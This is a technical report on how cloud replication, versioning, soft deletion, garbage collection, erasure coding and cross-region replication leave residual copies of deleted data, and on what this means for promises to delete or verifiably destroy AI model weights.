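# Residual copies of deleted data in cloud replication, snapshots and backups, and what they mean for deleting AI model weights

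## Cloud storage, model weights and the meaning of deletion

A residual copy is a copy of data that still exists after the data's owner has ordered its deletion. Large storage systems routinely produce residual copies because the replication, snapshots and backups that protect data against accidents also preserve it for a while after the owner deletes it. For most customers, a copy that remains for a few weeks is harmless, and sometimes it lets them recover data they deleted by mistake. Residual copies matter more when the data are the weights of an advanced AI model, the learned numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone who obtains one complete copy has the whole model.

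### Objects, buckets and regions

A cloud provider rents out computing power and storage over a network. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud are the largest. Customers send commands to store, fetch or delete data without ever handling a disk, and the provider's software picks the machines that carry out each command.

Much of the bulk data in the cloud sits in object storage. An object is a stored file together with its name and some metadata, such as its size and upload date. Each object belongs to a bucket, a named container. The customer sets rules for the bucket, such as who may read its contents, whether the service keeps old versions and when objects expire. Each bucket belongs to a region, a geographic area where the provider runs one or more groups of data centres. A customer who uploads the same file to a bucket in Frankfurt and another in Virginia has two objects,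 and deleting one leaves the other untouched.

Providers keep several copies of everything because hardware fails constantly at their scale. If one drive in a hundred fails each year, a provider with a million drives loses about 27 a day. The software spreads each object over several drives, usually in separate machines and often in separate buildings. When a drive fails, the software rebuilds the missing part from the others. A copy that the software keeps in sync with the original is called a replica.

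Replicas do not protect against mistakes. If an employee deletes the wrong file or a faulty program overwrites it, the software copies the change to every replica. Protecting against such errors requires copies that do not change with the original. A version is an earlier state of an object that the service keeps after someone overwrites or deletes the object. A snapshot is a record of a disk or dataset as it stood at one moment. A backup is a separate copy kept for a set time, called the retention period, to restore data after a loss. All three are meant to survive a delete command, so they can retain data that a customer wants to erase permanently.

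It also matters who made the copy. Replicas and internal backups are provider-made copies, which the provider creates in running its service and deletes on its own schedule, mostly out of the customer's sight. Snapshots, exports and second buckets in other regions are customer-made copies. The provider treats them like any other customer data and keeps them until the customer orders their deletion or a rule the customer has set takes effect. A provider's truthful confirmation that it has finished deleting its own copies therefore doesn't cover an export the customer made and forgot.

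### Weights and checkpoints as files

A model's weights are stored on disk as ordinary files of numbers. A model with a trillion weights takes up one terabyte if each number occupies one byte, and two terabytes at two bytes each. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte. A portable drive from an electronics shop holds that much. A storage service replicates these files like any others, and keeps old versions if the customer has asked for that.

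A checkpoint is a saved state of a model during training. Engineers save one at intervals so that they do not lose the whole run if it crashes. Besides the weights, a checkpoint usually includes extra data for resuming training. The widely used Adam training method, for example, keeps two running averages for every weight, so a full checkpoint can be several times the size of the weights alone. Each checkpoint contains a model that someone could run. The last few before the end of a run may be nearly as capable as the finished model, so deleting the final files achieves little if the checkpoints remain.

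A surviving copy is very valuable because its holder can skip training, which is the expensive part. Barnett points out that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors to train but only a few to run.

People also speak of deleting things *from* a model, which is a different operation. The usual name for it is machine unlearning, and Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, complain that researchers now apply the name to almost anything that makes a model withhold information. Their own definition is strict. Let D be the training data and F the part that the model should forget. The developer could in principle discard the model and train a new one on everything in D except F. An unlearning procedure takes the model trained on D and returns an altered model, and it succeeds exactly if the altered model follows the same probability distribution as the retrained one. (Training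 involves chance, so the comparison is between distributions of possible models.) Large models rarely allow this, and most work settles for an approximate version:

Dist(𝓛(Θ′), 𝓛(Θ_R)) ≤ τ

Here Θ′ is the altered model, Θ_R is the model retrained without F, 𝓛 is the distribution of each model, and τ is the largest distance between the two distributions that the developer will tolerate.

Unlearning thus produces an altered model, whereas deleting the files should leave no model at all. Erasing training documents from a bucket leaves their influence in the weights. Unlearning doesn't change the old weights file, so anyone who restores that file from a backup has the model as it was before the procedure. Yoon and colleagues also describe a weakness familiar to people who work with storage, which is that many methods called unlearning only stop a model from giving the unwanted answer. A little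 further training, or just converting the weights to a lower numerical precision, can bring the supposedly forgotten material back.

### Four meanings of "deleted"

Stored files, too, can still exist after they disappear from view. When someone calls a file deleted, the word can mean any of the following.

| Meaning | What is true of the file | Who could still get it back |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden from the owner | It no longer appears in listings, and ordinary requests for it fail | The owner, with another command |
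| Beyond the owner's recovery | No command open to the owner restores it | The provider's staff, from a replica or an internal backup |
| Beyond the provider's recovery | The provider's systems offer no route to it | Someone who examines the drives or tapes directly |
| No readable trace | No medium holds anything from which a person could reconstruct it | Nobody |

Suppose an engineer deletes a one-terabyte file of weights from a bucket with versioning switched on, a setting that makes the service keep earlier versions of every object. The service adds a marker that hides the file, but it keeps all the data and continues to bill for it. The file disappears from the listing and a request to download it returns an error, so a colleague who checks will conclude that the weights are gone. Days later, anyone with the right permissions can still remove the marker and restore the file byte for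 byte. The engineer has deleted the file only in the first sense in the table.

The owner can put the file beyond her own recovery by also deleting the old version, provided she has no access to another copy. After that, she depends on the provider's own processes to remove its replicas and backups. To leave no readable trace, someone has to overwrite the data or destroy the medium. If the data were encrypted, destroying every copy of the key also works, because the remaining bits are then unreadable. What counts as readable depends partly on the reader, because a forensic laboratory can recover data that an ordinary customer cannot.

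Each of these meanings of deletion applies to one copy at a time. An object can be completely erased from one region while an exported copy remains intact in another. A claim that a model's weights have been deleted covers every copy, so its accuracy depends on the copy that was deleted least thoroughly.

### Why anyone would need confirmation

Doubt about whether deleted data is really gone matters more to an AI company that has promised to destroy a model than to a customer clearing out old files. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made such a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Section 6.2 of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) dealt with a model that needed stronger safeguards, labelled ASL-3, than the company had ready. The ASL-3 security measures were meant to give strong protection against most attackers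 who might try to steal the weights, including criminal groups and terrorist organisations, but not against state programmes aimed specifically at Anthropic.

If the company could not put these safeguards in place at once, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could approve an interim measure that gave the same assurance. The policy's example was moving the weights to an isolated, single-purpose network. If no interim measure was adequate, Anthropic said, "we will delete model weights." The company expected that this would rarely be necessary.

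The matching rule for models already in use was less strict. Anthropic would withdraw the model, replace it with a weaker one, and could bring it back once the safeguards were ready. Deletion is supposed to be irreversible, so its definition matters, but the deletion clause neither defined the word nor named a way to confirm the result. The clause's purpose gives some guidance. Anthropic would be deleting the weights because it could not protect them from theft, and a thief with an engineer's stolen credentials could restore any hidden version that the engineer could. Merely hiding the weights would therefore have defeated the clause's purpose. It is harder to say whether the provider's backups also had to be deleted, since that depends on how well the provider guards them.

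Insiders are another difficulty. Version 2.2 excluded from the ASL-3 security standard any employee who had standing access to the systems that process weights or could request temporary access. Anthropic reasoned that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not much affect the level of risk. That may be fair for the threats it had in mind, mainly large numbers of people misusing an unguarded model. It is less reassuring for deletion, because these employees are the best placed to keep a copy, and if even one of them did, the weights would still exist.

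The promise to delete weights predates version 2.2, which changed only a footnote about insiders and was the last version to include the promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February 2026, does not include it. Neither does Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, which was still the latest version when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December 2026. In the changelog, Anthropic calls version 3.0 a "comprehensive rewrite" and does not mention the promise.

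Anthropic explained the rewrite in general terms. The earlier policy committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now argues that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It has therefore separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following alone. An unconditional promise to destroy an expensive model is hard to reconcile with that reasoning, although Anthropic does not draw the connection in the policy. The closest remaining commitments are to delay development and deployment in certain circumstances, for instance when the company has a clear lead, and a delay leaves the weights in storage. Companies can also promise to preserve the weights of models they retire, and they then need to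 know just as exactly which copies the promise covers.

Confirming deletion would be harder still under an international limit on training. Some proposals avoid the problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban new training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations, a count of the arithmetic used to train a model, but let people keep using existing AI. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) starts from the same number but would have states prohibit both the use and "possession" of any system above it. Under that wording, keeping such a model in cloud storage would be a breach even if nobody used it, and so would keeping a forgotten snapshot of it.

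Destroying such models has a practical advantage over leaving them idle. As long as the weights exist, somebody has to monitor every cluster that could run them, and there are many small clusters. Destruction would end the need for monitoring if the other parties believed it had happened, but Barnett doubts that they could. He argues that once other states know a model exists, its owner may be unable to convince them that every copy is gone, even when that is true. Training spreads the weights over many chips and leaves many checkpoints, and a developer who wanted to keep a copy could extract one much more easily than any outsider could. He calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem" and concludes that it is safer not to train catastrophically dangerous models at all.

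He bases his case on how easily people can copy software and how developers train models, and does not discuss replicas, snapshots or backups. These create extra copies even when nobody intends to cheat. A developer acting in good faith may delete every file it can find and still have a snapshot taken automatically on a schedule that an engineer set up two years earlier.

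## What a delete command does to stored data

A delete command usually leaves the data in place and changes only the index, the part of a storage system that records which pieces of data belong to each name and where they are on disk. Removing a file's entry from the index takes a fraction of a second, while writing zeros over a one-terabyte file of weights would take nearly an hour and a half at 200 megabytes a second, a typical speed for a hard disk. Most storage systems therefore remove the entry first and deal with the data later.

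Wasabi, a cloud storage company, says it first marks a file as deleted, so that requests for it fail, then removes the file's metadata from its database and overwrites the space in a background process. Google Cloud divides deletion into four stages: the request, a recovery period, logical deletion from the systems in daily use, and expiry from backups. Logical deletion removes the references to the data, so the service can no longer reach it, even if nothing has overwritten it.

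In the meantime, anyone who can read the disks without going through the index can still find the data. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) examines this problem in vector databases, which store documents as lists of numbers so that software can search them by meaning. In the paper's scenario, a company deletes a record, sees that the database no longer returns it, and concludes that it has been erased without checking the storage files. A database administrator, a cloud employee or someone who obtains a backup can still read the record in those files, and the database's access logs won't record that they did.

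### Versions and delete markers

In a versioned bucket, a plain delete only hides the file behind a marker. In Amazon's S3 storage service, this delete marker has its own version ID and becomes the file's current version, according to AWS's *Deleting object versions from a versioning-enabled bucket*. To remove data permanently, the customer has to specify its version in the delete command.

Overwriting a file doesn't remove the old data either. In an example from AWS's *Amazon S3 FAQs*, a customer uploads a 4 GB file and later a 5 GB file under the same name. The bucket then holds both files, and AWS charges for both. A single S3 object can be as large as 50 TB, so the same rules cover a complete weights file.

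Suppose a team uploads a one-terabyte file of weights to a storage bucket and overwrites it twice with newly trained weights. The bucket now holds versions v1, v2 and v3, and the team then sends five commands.

| Command | What the bucket holds afterwards | Billed storage | Result of an ordinary download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain delete | v1, v2, v3 and a delete marker | 3 TB | "Not found" error |
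| Delete v3 by its version ID | v1, v2 and the delete marker | 2 TB | "Not found" error |
| Delete the marker by its version ID | v1 and v2 | 2 TB | v2 |
| Delete v2 by its version ID | v1 | 1 TB | v1 |
| Delete v1 by its version ID | Nothing | None | "Not found" error |

The download fails in the same way after the first command, when the bucket still holds three terabytes, as it does after the last, when the bucket is empty. The third command removes the delete marker, which makes an older model available again, so someone tidying up could restore that model by accident.

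AWS's *Troubleshooting versioning* advises customers to check whether a deletion is permanent by listing every version in the bucket. The deletion is permanent if neither the object nor a delete marker appears. Customers can also request a specific version's metadata, which S3 returns as long as that version exists.

Automatic expiry rules can mislead in the same way. Customers can tell S3 to expire files after a set number of days, but in a versioned bucket that rule only adds a delete marker. To remove the data, they must also tell S3 to expire older versions. A team that sets only a 30-day expiry will keep storing and paying for every model it believes it has deleted.

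Suspending versioning doesn't delete the versions a bucket already holds. According to AWS's *Deleting objects from versioning-suspended buckets*, a delete request in such a bucket that doesn't specify a version removes at most the "null" version, which has no ordinary version ID. The other versions remain until the owner deletes them by ID or a lifecycle rule removes them.

### Soft deletion

Soft deletion hides data after a delete command but lets the customer restore it for a set period. Google launched it for Cloud Storage in March 2024 and turned it on by default for all new and existing buckets. Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete* explains the choice by citing surveys in which customers ranked accidental and malicious deletion among their main data protection concerns. The default period is seven days, but customers can extend it to 90 days or turn the feature off.

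The protection applies whether a delete command, an automatic rule or an overwrite removes the object. The customer can then list or restore the object but can't permanently delete it early. Google Cloud applies changes to the setting only to later deletions, so a file deleted under a seven-day policy stays for seven days even if someone then switches the policy off.

These restrictions stop an intruder with an administrator's password from quickly wiping out a company's data. They also apply to an owner who wants the weights gone the same day. That owner has to turn off soft deletion first, wait up to about 30 seconds for the change to spread, and then delete the file.

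In a Google bucket that uses both versioning and soft deletion, a plain delete turns the live object into an older version, and deleting that version starts its soft deletion period. If the team in the example had used such a bucket and deleted all three versions in one afternoon, Google would have kept three terabytes for another week. Restoring a file doesn't shorten the period, because Google creates a new live copy and keeps the soft-deleted one until the period ends.

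Soft deletion can produce many copies of checkpoints, since training software often saves repeatedly to the same file name. Under the default seven-day setting, a program that overwrites a one-terabyte checkpoint every hour would leave 168 soft-deleted copies in the bucket at any time. To reduce costs, Google advises customers to keep short-lived data in a separate bucket with soft deletion turned off, which also leaves developers fewer residual copies to account for. A single forgotten file may not cost enough to draw attention. At two cents per gigabyte per month, the price in Google's 2024 example, a terabyte costs about $4.60 for the week.

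To delete a whole project, its unit for grouping a customer's resources, Google first sends a signal to suspend operations to each of its products that holds the project's data. After an internal recovery period, it sends a second signal to begin logical deletion and waits for every product to acknowledge it, repeating the signal if necessary.

### Garbage collection and compaction

When the last reference to a piece of data is gone, the bytes are still on the disk. Garbage collection finds them and frees their space.

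The common mark-and-sweep method works in two passes. Suppose a disk has six blocks, with the weights in blocks 1, 2 and 5, another file in block 3, and the rest free. After the owner deletes the weights, the collector goes through the index and marks each block that a remaining file uses, in this case only block 3. It then sweeps across the disk and adds every unmarked block to the list of free space. Blocks 1, 2 and 5 still contain the weights. If the next upload fills blocks 1 and 2, a third of the weights remains in block 5 until other data overwrites it.

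Collectors run at intervals because checking a large store takes a lot of work and a mistake can destroy data that is still needed. For example, an upload in progress may have written blocks that the index doesn't list yet, and a collector that ran too soon would delete them.

Systems that append data take longer to remove deleted records. Many databases and storage systems never change a record in place but write each new item after the previous one, which is fast and makes it easier to recover from a crash. To delete a record, they add an item called a tombstone, which marks the earlier record as deleted. They reclaim the space later through compaction, which copies only the live records into a new file and frees the old one.

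Compaction takes a lot of work because the system must copy the data it keeps. If a one-gigabyte file contains 100 megabytes of deleted records, the system must rewrite the other 900 megabytes to free their space. It makes sense to wait until more of the file is garbage, so a deleted record surrounded by long-lived data may remain on disk longest.

A widely used append-style design, the log-structured merge tree, arranges its files in levels. New records enter at the top, and compaction gradually merges them into larger files further down. An old record may sit at the bottom while its deletion marker, or tombstone, is still near the top. According to *Lethe* (2020), a paper on deletion in these databases, the delete becomes permanent only when the tombstone takes part in a compaction with the last level. The delay depends on the number of levels and on how quickly users add new records, so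 a database that receives few new records may keep deleted data longer than a busy one. In some cases the system keeps recycling a tombstone in the middle levels, and the delay has no upper limit. Operators can end the delay by compacting the entire tree, but reads and writes stall during the compaction.

Amazon uses this kind of design inside S3. *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) describes ShardStore, the software Amazon was then introducing on the machines that hold customers' objects. The paper's slides describe a log-structured merge tree that supports append-only storage and already held hundreds of petabytes in 2021. With append-only storage, a delete that names a version can end the customer's access at once, but the bytes remain until the system reclaims the space.

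Google makes the same trade-off in its Bigtable database. Rewriting tables to remove deleted entries takes a lot of computing resources, so Google does it at regular intervals and allows time for two major collection cycles before it counts the data as gone from active systems. *Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases* (Chakraborty et al., 2026) finds that most deletion methods control only the data that remains visible afterwards. The paper leaves how to control traces from the physical clean-up as an open problem.

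### Deleted data that comes back

Tombstones can also let data return after a successful delete. Suppose a database keeps a record on machines A, B and C, and C is down when a user deletes it. A and B each write a tombstone. If C comes back soon, the machines compare records, the tombstone overrides the older record, and C deletes its copy too.

The database can't keep tombstones forever, because it has to read past them in every search. After a grace period, A and B discard both the record and its tombstone during compaction. If C returns after that, it still has the record, and no other machine has any sign that a user deleted it. This looks the same as if A and B had lost the record, so the database may copy it back to them.

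In *Architecting a Centralized Platform for Data Deletion at Netflix*, Netflix engineers Arvind and Liu describe an incident from the month before their talk. A configuration error left processes in a Cassandra database down for more than 24 hours, longer than the grace period, and deleted data reappeared when the machine came back.

Finding such data is hard because Netflix copies it between systems. A record may start in Cassandra, then go to a search index, a cache for fast access and a file in S3 for backup or analysis. Deleting the original leaves the other copies in place. Netflix therefore built a central service that sends each delete to every known copy. Its audit jobs repeatedly compare database backups with a list of identifiers whose data should be gone, so data that survives one round is found in the next.

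When Arvind and Liu gave their figures, the team had identified 1,300 datasets with data eligible for deletion, audited 125 of them, and found 76.8 billion rows to delete. These rows included records from test accounts and former customers as well as data left by failed deletions, so the total isn't a count of data that came back.

To reassure teams that feared losing data by mistake, Netflix's service also copies the full contents of each deleted record to a journal in cheap storage and keeps the copy for 30 days. A developer that must destroy a model would need to know about any such journal and empty it too.

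*Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) calls a deletion "timed" if it happens at once or by a known deadline, and "thorough" if the system sends a delete request to every part that may hold a copy. The paper finds that Elasticsearch, a popular search database, provides neither. A deletion can be thorough in this sense without physically erasing anything.

Weights are normally stored as files in object storage rather than in Cassandra rows. But an object store's index is often a distributed database too, so its designers have to guard against the same failure. If a deleted index entry reappeared before garbage collection had freed the data, the file could become accessible again. Once other data had overwritten the blocks, restoring the entry would not recover the file.

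### Destroying the key instead of the data

A provider can destroy the key to encrypted data, which makes the data unreadable without waiting for the garbage collector. Google routinely uses this method, called cryptographic erasure, in Cloud Storage.

The keys usually form a hierarchy. In a typical arrangement, the service divides a file into chunks and encrypts each with its own data key. It then encrypts, or "wraps", the data keys with a higher key that it keeps in a separate system. For a chunk d, a data key k and a wrapping key K, the service stores

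c = E_k(d) and w = E_K(k)

where E means encryption with the key shown beside it. To read the chunk, the service uses K to recover k from w, and then uses k to recover d from c.

A terabyte of weights in one-gigabyte chunks would need 1,000 data keys. At a common key length of 32 bytes, they total 32 kilobytes, which the provider can destroy almost instantly. Google can therefore complete logical deletion before it has overwritten all the encrypted blocks. Destroying the keys can also make backups from before the delete unreadable, since their contents are encrypted.

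If the provider destroys only the data key k but a backup still holds its wrapped form w, anyone with access to K can unwrap w and read the chunk. Destroying K prevents this, but also makes every other file whose keys depend on K unreadable. A customer who expects to destroy a model one day can avoid that loss by giving the model a wrapping key that protects nothing else.

*Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets conditions for relying on cryptographic erasure. The July 2025 draft advises against the method if sensitive data was stored before encryption was turned on, because unencrypted remnants may survive. It also requires destroying every copy of the key, and warns about keys in backups or in escrow, where another party holds a spare. NIST said when it released the final text that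 it had added guidance on when keys managed outside the storage device are acceptable.

Even if an encryption key is fully destroyed, copies that don't depend on it remain usable. A model has to be decrypted to run, so the machines serving it hold a usable copy in memory and possibly on their local disks. A copy in another bucket may be encrypted with a different key. A downloaded copy has only the protection, if any, that the person who downloaded it chose to apply.

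A surviving copy of the key is harder to spot because it is so small. Moving a terabyte out of a data centre takes time and may trigger an alarm, but a 32-byte key can be written on a scrap of paper as 64 characters. An insider who kept the wrapping key could restore the model if the encrypted files and wrapped data keys still existed somewhere. With cryptographic erasure, an honest provider has an easier job because it must track every copy of a few keys instead of every encrypted copy of the data. Proving to a suspicious outsider that no copy of the keys survives is still as hard as proving that no copy of the data does.

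### Retired disks and flash drives

Drives may still hold data when they fail or become obsolete. Google tracks its storage equipment by barcode from purchase to destruction. Its staff overwrite each retired hard drive with zeros and check that no data remains. If they can't erase a drive, they store it securely until they can crush or shred it.

NIST distinguishes three levels of treatment: clear, purge and destroy. Clearing protects against someone who reads the drive in the ordinary way. Purging makes recovery infeasible even for an advanced laboratory, but may leave the drive reusable. Destroying gives the same protection as purging and makes the drive unusable.

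The draft guidelines discourage shredding for all but the least sensitive data, because modern drives store data so densely that fragments may remain readable. This is less worrying in Google's case because it encrypts stored customer data and also uses full-disk encryption on its hard drives, so a laboratory that recovered a fragment would still need the keys to read it.

According to *Security Guidelines for Storage Infrastructure* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2026), another NIST draft, overwriting works on magnetic disks but not on flash drives, because they don't overwrite data in place. A flash drive writes the new data to fresh cells and leaves the old ones for internal clean-up. It also has spare capacity that users can't address. In an example from the 2025 draft, a drive with 1,024 GB of physical storage offers its user only 900 GB, so trying to fill the whole drive with zeros could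 leave up to 124 GB untouched. Erase commands built into the drive can reach those areas if the manufacturer implemented them correctly.

Cloud customers can't do any of this themselves, and a single drive may contain several customers' data. When one customer leaves, the provider can erase just that customer's portion and keep the drive in service. In its draft, NIST accepts this as a practical choice but prefers erasing the whole device, because data may have spilled into areas that partial erasure misses, such as damaged blocks the drive has taken out of use.

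For storage that the owner can't physically reach, the draft concludes that cryptographic erasure "may be the only viable option." It also advises organisations to find out, before putting sensitive data there, how they could erase it. Chandramouli and Hibbard published the final version, Revision 2, on 26 September 2025, replacing guidelines from December 2014. BitRaser, which sells data-erasure software, says in its summary of the final text that cryptographic erasure remains the only viable method for virtual storage.

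Revision 2 leaves most other technical instructions to outside standards, chiefly IEEE 2883, which is published by an engineers' association. The part of that series on cloud and virtual storage, IEEE 2883.2, was still under development according to an undated presentation by SNIA, a storage industry association.

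## Replication between machines, data centres and regions

Erasing or destroying a single drive rarely removes a file from a cloud service, because the software rebuilds the missing data from other drives, as it does when a drive fails. To remove the file, the owner's delete command has to reach every place that holds a copy or a piece of it. Whether it does depends largely on who set up the copying.

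### Whole copies and erasure coding

The simplest way to survive hardware failure is to keep several whole copies. *f4* (Muralidhar, Lloyd and colleagues, 2014) describes how Facebook's original photo store, Haystack, kept three copies of each file, two in one data centre and one in another. Redundancy across the disks in each machine added another 20%, so Facebook used 3.6 bytes of disk for every byte it stored.

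Erasure coding gives similar protection in less space. The system cuts a file into data fragments, calculates extra parity fragments from them, and puts each fragment on a different machine. If some fragments are lost, the system can rebuild them from the others.

For example, suppose two data fragments are 0110 and 1010. The parity fragment is their XOR, which has a 1 wherever the two differ and a 0 wherever they agree, giving 1100. If the machine holding 0110 fails, taking the XOR of 1100 and 1010 recovers 0110.

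Most large systems use Reed-Solomon codes, which allow several parity fragments. Shen, Cai and colleagues, in *A Survey of the Past, Present, and Future of Erasure Coding*, give the general form. With k data fragments D₁ to D_k, each parity fragment is a weighted sum:

P_j = α₁ⱼD₁ + α₂ⱼD₂ + … + α_kⱼD_k

The α's are fixed coefficients, and the arithmetic is defined so that results always fit in the same number of bits. The code's designers choose the coefficients so that any k fragments, data or parity, give enough equations to solve for all k data fragments.

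Facebook's later system, f4, stored data in blocks, typically of 1 GB each, and added four parity blocks to every ten data blocks. Each group of fourteen is called a stripe, and its data survives the loss of any four blocks. A one-terabyte file of weights would make 100 stripes and take up 1.4 TB, against 3 TB for three whole copies.

Other companies use similar proportions. Shen and colleagues list six data fragments and three parity fragments for Google's Colossus file system, 12 and four for Microsoft's Azure, and 17 and three for the backup company Backblaze. Amazon's S3 also uses erasure coding, according to High Scalability's *Behind AWS S3’s Massive Scale*.

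### What leftover fragments reveal

One surviving whole copy is enough to restore a file. Under Facebook's erasure code, someone would need ten fragments of the same stripe and, once the index entry is gone, would also have to work out which blocks belong together.

The difference matters while a system is gradually reusing the space of a deleted file. Suppose that at some moment each drive has an even chance of having overwritten its part, independently of the others. With three whole copies, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − (1/2)³, or 87.5%. With 14 fragments, the chance that at least ten survive is

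(1001 + 364 + 91 + 14 + 1) / 16,384 ≈ 9%

The numbers in brackets are the number of ways exactly 10, 11, 12, 13 or 14 fragments can survive. Real drives don't reuse space independently, so these figures are only an illustration. They also apply to only one stripe, and restoring the terabyte would require all 100 stripes.

Someone with too few fragments to rebuild a file may still be able to read part of it. The data fragments are usually plain pieces of the original, so that the service can read them without any calculation. Nine of the ten data fragments from every stripe would therefore contain 90% of the weights, if the file was unencrypted. A model missing a tenth of its weights would not work properly, but whoever held it could try to repair it with further training. Parity fragments reveal much less, because four of them alone provide only four equations in ten unknowns, which isn't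 enough to recover even one data fragment.

Encryption makes both fragments and whole copies unreadable to anyone without the key. Erasure coding adds protection only when too few fragments remain to rebuild the file, and providers design their systems to prevent that while the file is live.

Codes that span several data centres can combine one customer's data with another's. To survive the loss of a data centre, Facebook at first kept a second coded copy elsewhere, which raised the space used to 2.8 times the size of the original data. It then began replacing this with a more compact method, which paired block A in one data centre with an unrelated block B in another and stored the XOR of the two in a third. Each pair then took up three coded blocks instead of four, which reduced the space used to 2.1 times the original.

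If such a system erased only A and A's own parity, anyone with access to B and the XOR block could reconstruct A. B may belong to a different user who has no reason to delete it. Facebook avoided this problem by encrypting each file in f4 with its own key, held in a separate database, and destroying the key when the user deleted the file.

### Copies that follow the owner's delete

The provider makes the copies and fragments described so far. The customer sees one file in one bucket and sends one delete command, which the provider's software has to carry out on every copy and fragment. At Facebook, the routing software sent each delete to every physical copy and kept retrying until all of them had confirmed it.

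Cloud providers normally store a file in more than one place within its region. According to Google Cloud's *Data availability and durability*, a bucket in a single region keeps data in at least two availability zones, which are separate sites that should not fail together. Google confirms an upload only once the data is in two zones. Microsoft keeps three copies in the region, and the customer chooses whether to keep them in one data centre or across three zones.

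Both companies also offer a storage option in which the provider maintains copies in a second region. The customer selects this option but has no second bucket to manage and no separate command for deleting the distant copy.

Azure's version, geo-redundant storage, writes three copies in the primary region and then sends the data to a secondary region hundreds of miles away, where it makes three more. The secondary is usually less than 15 minutes behind, though Microsoft guarantees no maximum. Customers can normally read from the secondary only if the primary fails and the account switches over, but for an extra charge they can do so at any time, through a separate address that adds "-secondary" to the account name.

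Microsoft describes this delay for writes and updates. If deletes are delayed too, a customer with read access to the secondary could still download a deleted file from it for some minutes. If a disaster made the secondary the new primary before the delete arrived, the file could return to the live account. Microsoft warns that such a switch may lose recent writes, and there is no obvious reason why recent deletes would be safer.

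Google's multi-region buckets keep data in at least two places 100 miles or more apart. Google treats the copies as a single bucket that always has one current state. It says the service won't serve out-of-date versions after a regional outage, or undo later overwrites when the lost region comes back. That should prevent a deleted file from returning, although Google doesn't mention deletes.

Google aims to copy 99.9% of newly written objects to the second region within an hour, and all of them within 12 hours. It counts uploads, rewrites, copies and compositions as newly written, so the targets don't cover how quickly the second region erases its data after a delete. A customer can still reasonably expect a deleted file to become inaccessible everywhere at once.

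### Copies that may ignore it

The other kind of replication copies files from one bucket to another, which may be in a different region or belong to a different company. The customer writes the rule that makes these copies, so they are customer-made. Providers call them replicas, but many remain after the customer deletes the original.

In Amazon S3, whether deleting a file also affects its replica depends on how the customer deletes it and on the format of the replication rule. Under the older format, S3 copies the delete marker from a plain delete to the destination, which hides the file there too. Under the newer format, S3 does not copy the marker by default. A rule counts as the older format if it has no Filter element, according to AWS's *What does Amazon S3 replicate?*

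A company's old and new replication rules can therefore treat the same delete command in opposite ways. AWS's *Managing delete marker replication in Amazon S3* once advised customers to use the older format if they had to comply with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Since November 2020, customers have been able to turn on the copying of delete markers under the newer format, except in rules that select files by tag. A team that replicates only the checkpoints tagged "keep", for example, can't copy the markers that its plain deletes create.

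S3 never copies deletions made by lifecycle rules, which automatically expire files after a set time. According to AWS's *Replicating delete markers between buckets*, this holds even if the customer has switched on copying of delete markers. AWS wrote in its 2017 documentation that "only customer actions are replicated." Each lifecycle rule applies to one bucket, so a customer can keep files for 30 days in a working bucket and for years in an archive. A team that wants automatic expiry in both buckets has to set the rule in each.

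In either format, deleting a version by its ID permanently removes it from the source bucket only. AWS chose this to protect customers from malicious deletions, but it also means that an owner who deletes every version at the source leaves every replicated version intact at the destination.

For the GDPR, AWS advised copying the delete markers and setting lifecycle rules in both buckets so that hidden versions eventually expire. This can remove the data from both buckets without anyone having to specify each version to delete, but only after the waiting period in each rule.

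If one replication rule copies files from bucket A to bucket B and another copies from B to C, S3 doesn't pass A's files on to C by default. Someone can still send them there with a separate batch job, so an investigator can't rule out a third copy by reading the two rules. Removing a replication rule also leaves the copies it has already made, so there may be copies that no current rule accounts for.

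Tencent Cloud, like S3, does not copy the deletion of a named version or the effects of lifecycle rules. Alibaba Cloud does copy the effects of lifecycle rules, but warns that if a rule deletes a file during replication, the copy may still finish and remain at the destination.

Google's replication between separate buckets does not copy deletions. It also gives each copy new timestamps, so a search for files created before a certain date could miss a replica that arrived later. According to Google Cloud's *Use cross-bucket replication*, files larger than one gibibyte (slightly more than a gigabyte) can take several hours to copy, so an engineer who sets up replication for a terabyte of weights may find nothing in the destination bucket an hour later.

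On Azure, customers can set up a similar service called object replication, which is separate from geo-redundant storage. Unlike Amazon's default, it copies deletes from the source account to the destination. The data still survives in both accounts after an ordinary delete, because the service requires versioning in both and the delete only turns the current version into an earlier one. If the destination is locked against changes, a delete can succeed at the source but fail at the destination.

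Azure also allows the source and destination to belong to different organisations, so an organisation that deletes its own file might depend on another to remove the remaining copies. Microsoft disabled replication between organisations by default for storage accounts created from 15 December 2023, but older accounts may still permit it.

### Weights in three buckets

Suppose a developer keeps a one-terabyte file of weights in a versioned S3 bucket in Frankfurt, under account A. S3 copies the file to a bucket in Ireland, also under account A, and to a bucket in Oregon under account B, which belongs to a partner company. Both replication rules use the newer format with its default settings. The partner owns its copy and controls the key that encrypts it.

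The developer first sends a plain delete in Frankfurt, then deletes the file's only version there by its ID, and finally closes account A.

| Stage | Frankfurt (account A) | Ireland (account A) | Oregon (account B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the plain delete | Hidden, but restorable | Available | Available |
| After the versioned delete | No version left in the bucket | Available | Available |
| First 90 days after closing account A | No version left in the bucket | Available again if the account reopens | Available |
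| After 90 days | No version left in the bucket | AWS deletes the file | Available |

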